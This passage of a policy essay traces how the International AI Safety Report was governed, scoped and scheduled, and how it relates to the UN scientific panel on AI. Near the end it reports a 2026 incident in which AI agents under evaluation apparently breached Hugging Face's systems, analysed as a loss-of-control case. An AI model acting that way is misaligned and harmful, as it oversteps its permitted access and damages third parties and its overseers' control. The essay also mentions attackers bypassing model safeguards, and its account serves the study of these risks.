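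The other argument for not requiring unanimous approval is that it keeps scientists in control of the Report. With a veto, Seoighe could have insisted on a more optimistic tone, and the US could have delayed the 2026 edition or demanded changes before consenting. Instead, his view went into an appendix, the US was left off the list of backers, and both editions came out on time. The drawback is that the US faced few consequences for leaving, since it had never approved any findings that it would have had to retract.

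Pouget and colleagues described an intermediate design, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES), whose member states help set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a looser design for the UN, in which experts would draft an annual report and a council of governments could review it and add footnotes. This resembles the Bletchley rule on dissent, except that the footnotes would come from governments. Seoighe's objections appeared under his own name with "Ireland" in brackets, so readers had to guess whether the Irish government agreed with him.

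## How a commission for one report became a series

The UK originally planned one report in two versions. Under its February 2024 rules, Bengio's team would publish the first version in the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one in the fourth. The UK government left any later reports to the secretariat, which would "explore options for delivering reports beyond 2024". Two years later the team had published five documents.

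| Publication | Date | Summit | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim version | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None | 18 writers, plus advisers and panel |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None | 13 writers, plus advisers and panel |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | India, February 2026 | Over 100 |

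The interim version was on time. The first full edition was four weeks late, but the delay mattered little because it still came out before the Paris summit. Both full editions appeared about two weeks before a summit. This gives ministers a reason to read them, but it also ties publication to the diplomatic calendar rather than to changes in the evidence.

The figures in the last column rise steadily, but they don't seem to be comparable. The January 2025 figure of 96 includes only the Chair, the panel, the writers and the senior advisers. In the 2026 edition, those groups total 92, including two advisers to the Chair, so "over 100" must include other people, perhaps reviewers or secretariat staff.

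### Keeping up with the field

OpenAI's o3 results came out during the eight weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the first full edition. In his Chair's note on the results, Bengio explained that o3 had improved partly because it used more computing power on each problem. This is expensive, but he pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that the cost could fall. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since his team assessed the risks. He also acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 handled open-ended work.

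The note was a sensible fix, but the problem was going to recur. In October 2025 the team started publishing Key Updates, short reports on recent developments. The first, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes took only weeks.

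They reported that, on one set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task the best AI systems could complete half the time had risen in a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours by October 2025, measured by how long the work takes a person. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from under 5% to about 26%. In an accompanying article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) recalled that in January, models trained to reason step by step had been a recent development with unclear implications. By October, millions of people were using them daily. Results on realistic work were weaker, with success rates below 40% on tests such as simulated customer service.

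*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. It reported that attackers given ten attempts got past a model's defences about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. The 2026 edition repeats the figure of 12 among its main developments, so the updates also served as early drafts of the next edition.

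The updates were faster to produce partly because fewer people were involved. The panel and senior advisers took part as usual, but neither update lists any reviewers from companies or civil society. That seems acceptable for a short document that a full edition will soon replace.

The timing of the updates was less helpful. The first came nine months after the full edition, the second only weeks later, and the next full edition ten weeks after that. An official who consulted the Report in the summer of 2025 was reading evidence from the previous December. Spacing the two updates evenly across the year would have done more to solve the problem Bengio described.

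Publishing more often also makes it easier to mistakenly compare figures that use different standards. The first Key Update gives two hours as the length of coding task that AI agents can complete half the time. The 2026 edition gives half an hour, but for tasks that agents can complete reliably, so the lower figure does not show a decline in ability.

### From frontier AI to "emerging risks"

The founding statement limited the Report to frontier AI. The January 2025 edition covered general-purpose AI and ranged much more widely, with sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. Many of these problems, such as discrimination in hiring, don't depend on the most advanced models.

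In 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted the Report to "emerging risks" and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They also removed the sections on market concentration and the research gap, though they do not mention these in their note on the change.

Bengio wrote that the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say who was consulted. He argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement the UN scientific panel. He and his colleagues also quoted the Bletchley Declaration on the particular risks at the frontier, and acknowledged that the countries had recognised broader concerns such as fairness and human rights. This is a fair reading of the history, and the 2026 edition is closer than the 2025 edition to what the UK announced in November 2023.

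The new boundary is not very clear, however. The team kept sections on jobs and on criminal uses of AI-generated content, including scams and fake intimate images, neither of which requires a frontier model. The second Key Update had reported that modified versions of freely downloadable image models were the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The team seems to have kept the risks it thought most likely to grow as AI improves, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to the Chair's judgement.

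Even before this, some critics thought the Report was too narrow. Pouget and colleagues said of the interim version that general-purpose AI is a small part of the field. The Report left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects on societies. They also objected that it covered risks but not benefits, though they accepted that a wider scope would slow the work.

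The narrow scope is probably right for a small team that has to publish every year. The objection about benefits is harder to dismiss, because a government cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking by reading only about risks. The reply that somebody else could assess the benefits was weak in 2024, but it became stronger in 2026, when the UN panel started assessing them.

### Who decided that the Report should continue

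Governments came closest to a public decision on further reports in Seoul, five days after the interim version came out. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU resolved to "work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". They did not specify who would write these reports, how often they would appear, or whether Bengio would stay on. Brazil, China and Ireland had members on the advisory panel but are not among the 27, although the EU represented Ireland. The clearest endorsement of further reports therefore does not include China, one of the two leading AI powers.

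DSIT announced on its web page for the first full edition that the UK had "agreed with participating countries" to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home, and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. DSIT did not list the countries or publish an agreement.

The second edition therefore rests on the UK's decision to continue, a general resolution by ministers in Seoul, and consent that other governments apparently gave in private. Its public basis is weaker than that of the first report, for which the UK at least issued a founding statement and listed the governments behind it. There is no evidence that any government objected, and nearly all of them kept their seats on the panel.

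The interim arrangement also has no end date and could easily last for years. To continue it, the UK only has to keep paying and appointing a Chair, but some thirty governments would have to agree on a new host to replace it.

### The Carnegie–Oxford proposal

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had recommended two separate assessments as a more permanent solution. They drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held that July on what should follow the UK-led report.

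The UN would produce the first report, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. Governments would be closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC, and each cycle could take several years. Independent scientists would write the second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little other influence. The argument for separating the reports was that the government involvement needed for wide political support would slow the work down.

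The annual report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates on four criteria, and described the ratings as initial indications:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

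The network linking the UK's AI safety institute with its foreign counterparts was the natural successor, because the British institute already ran the secretariat. But the institutes were new, and only ten countries and the EU had committed to having one. China had not. The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports, but it has only 38 members, which normally act by consensus. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but often depended on project-by-project funding.

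Pouget and colleagues did not want the UN to host the annual report. They doubted the UN's technical depth and thought that running a political process alongside a scientific one could compromise the scientists' independence. If only one process were possible, though, they considered a UN-led scientific report the most viable choice. They also accepted that the UK might have to carry on in the meantime.

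Governments have followed about half of this plan. There are now two assessments, a broad one at the UN and a narrow one under the UK, which independent scientists still write every year. But none of the three candidates has taken over as host. The OECD has become more involved. It has a seat on the panel, and Bengio's team used its research for the scenarios in the 2026 edition. The network of institutes has changed its focus. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. If the Report moved there now, more countries would formally own it, but it would depend on the UK almost as much.

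### The UN scientific panel

The UN half of the plan turned out differently. Pouget and colleagues had wanted governments to help write the UN's assessment. They had warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might dilute the treatment of risk without gaining the political support that makes a UN report worth having. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly still opted for a panel of 40 independent experts. The panel works on a yearly cycle, which makes it more like Bengio's existing project than the slow, negotiated assessment Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

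Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua, the preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety, along with uses of AI in health, education and agriculture. The 2026 edition of Bengio's Report had dropped or never covered much of this.

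On that evidence, the two bodies complement each other well. The UK-led Report examines a few severe risks in about 150 pages of technical detail, while the other body covers most of what AI might do to societies, good and bad. A government that finds the Report too gloomy or narrow can now consult a broader assessment from a body in which every UN member state has some stake.

The panel's next publication makes the division look less clear. On 21 September the panel released a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how three conditions that researchers had long associated with loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned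 goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

Loss of control is a central subject of Bengio's Report and has its own section in the 2026 edition. Key Updates were intended as rapid briefs on major new developments. Pouget and colleagues had expected the UN to be the slow partner, but the UN panel published an assessment within months of the incident.

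The two bodies also make similar arguments. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments may act too early on poor evidence or too late on good evidence. The UN panel's preliminary report describes almost the same problem. Some repetition is useful because governments outside the Bletchley process may take a warning more seriously from the UN. But the two bodies' agreement confirms less than it appears to, because Bengio leads both and they draw on much the same research. Ressa and the other 38 panel members provide some check on this overlap, as do the Report's own writers and advisers.

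Bengio holds both posts, so he can steer each body away from work the other is doing. A written division of work would be safer. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding under which the UN would formally request the annual report and use it as evidence. Instead, the main public statement of the relationship is a few lines in the 2026 edition about complementing the UN panel. The September brief suggests that those lines won't prevent duplication on frontier risks, where it is most likely.

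### After the second edition

As of early December 2026, news coverage and government pages showed no sign of a third edition, a Key Update that year, or a new chair or host. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, still describes the November update as the second of two. The Report also seemed to have no announced role at the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, although both full editions so far have come out shortly before a summit.

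The team could still be preparing another edition without having announced it. But the silence has lasted longer than it did after the first full edition, when the UK had published a new list of panel members and Bengio's team had released two Key Updates within ten months. The published arrangements have also expired. DSIT's announcement covered Bengio's role as Chair only for 2025, and Mila's contract ran until the end of March 2026. The UN panel, by contrast, has a date for its next annual report, which Mila expects to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
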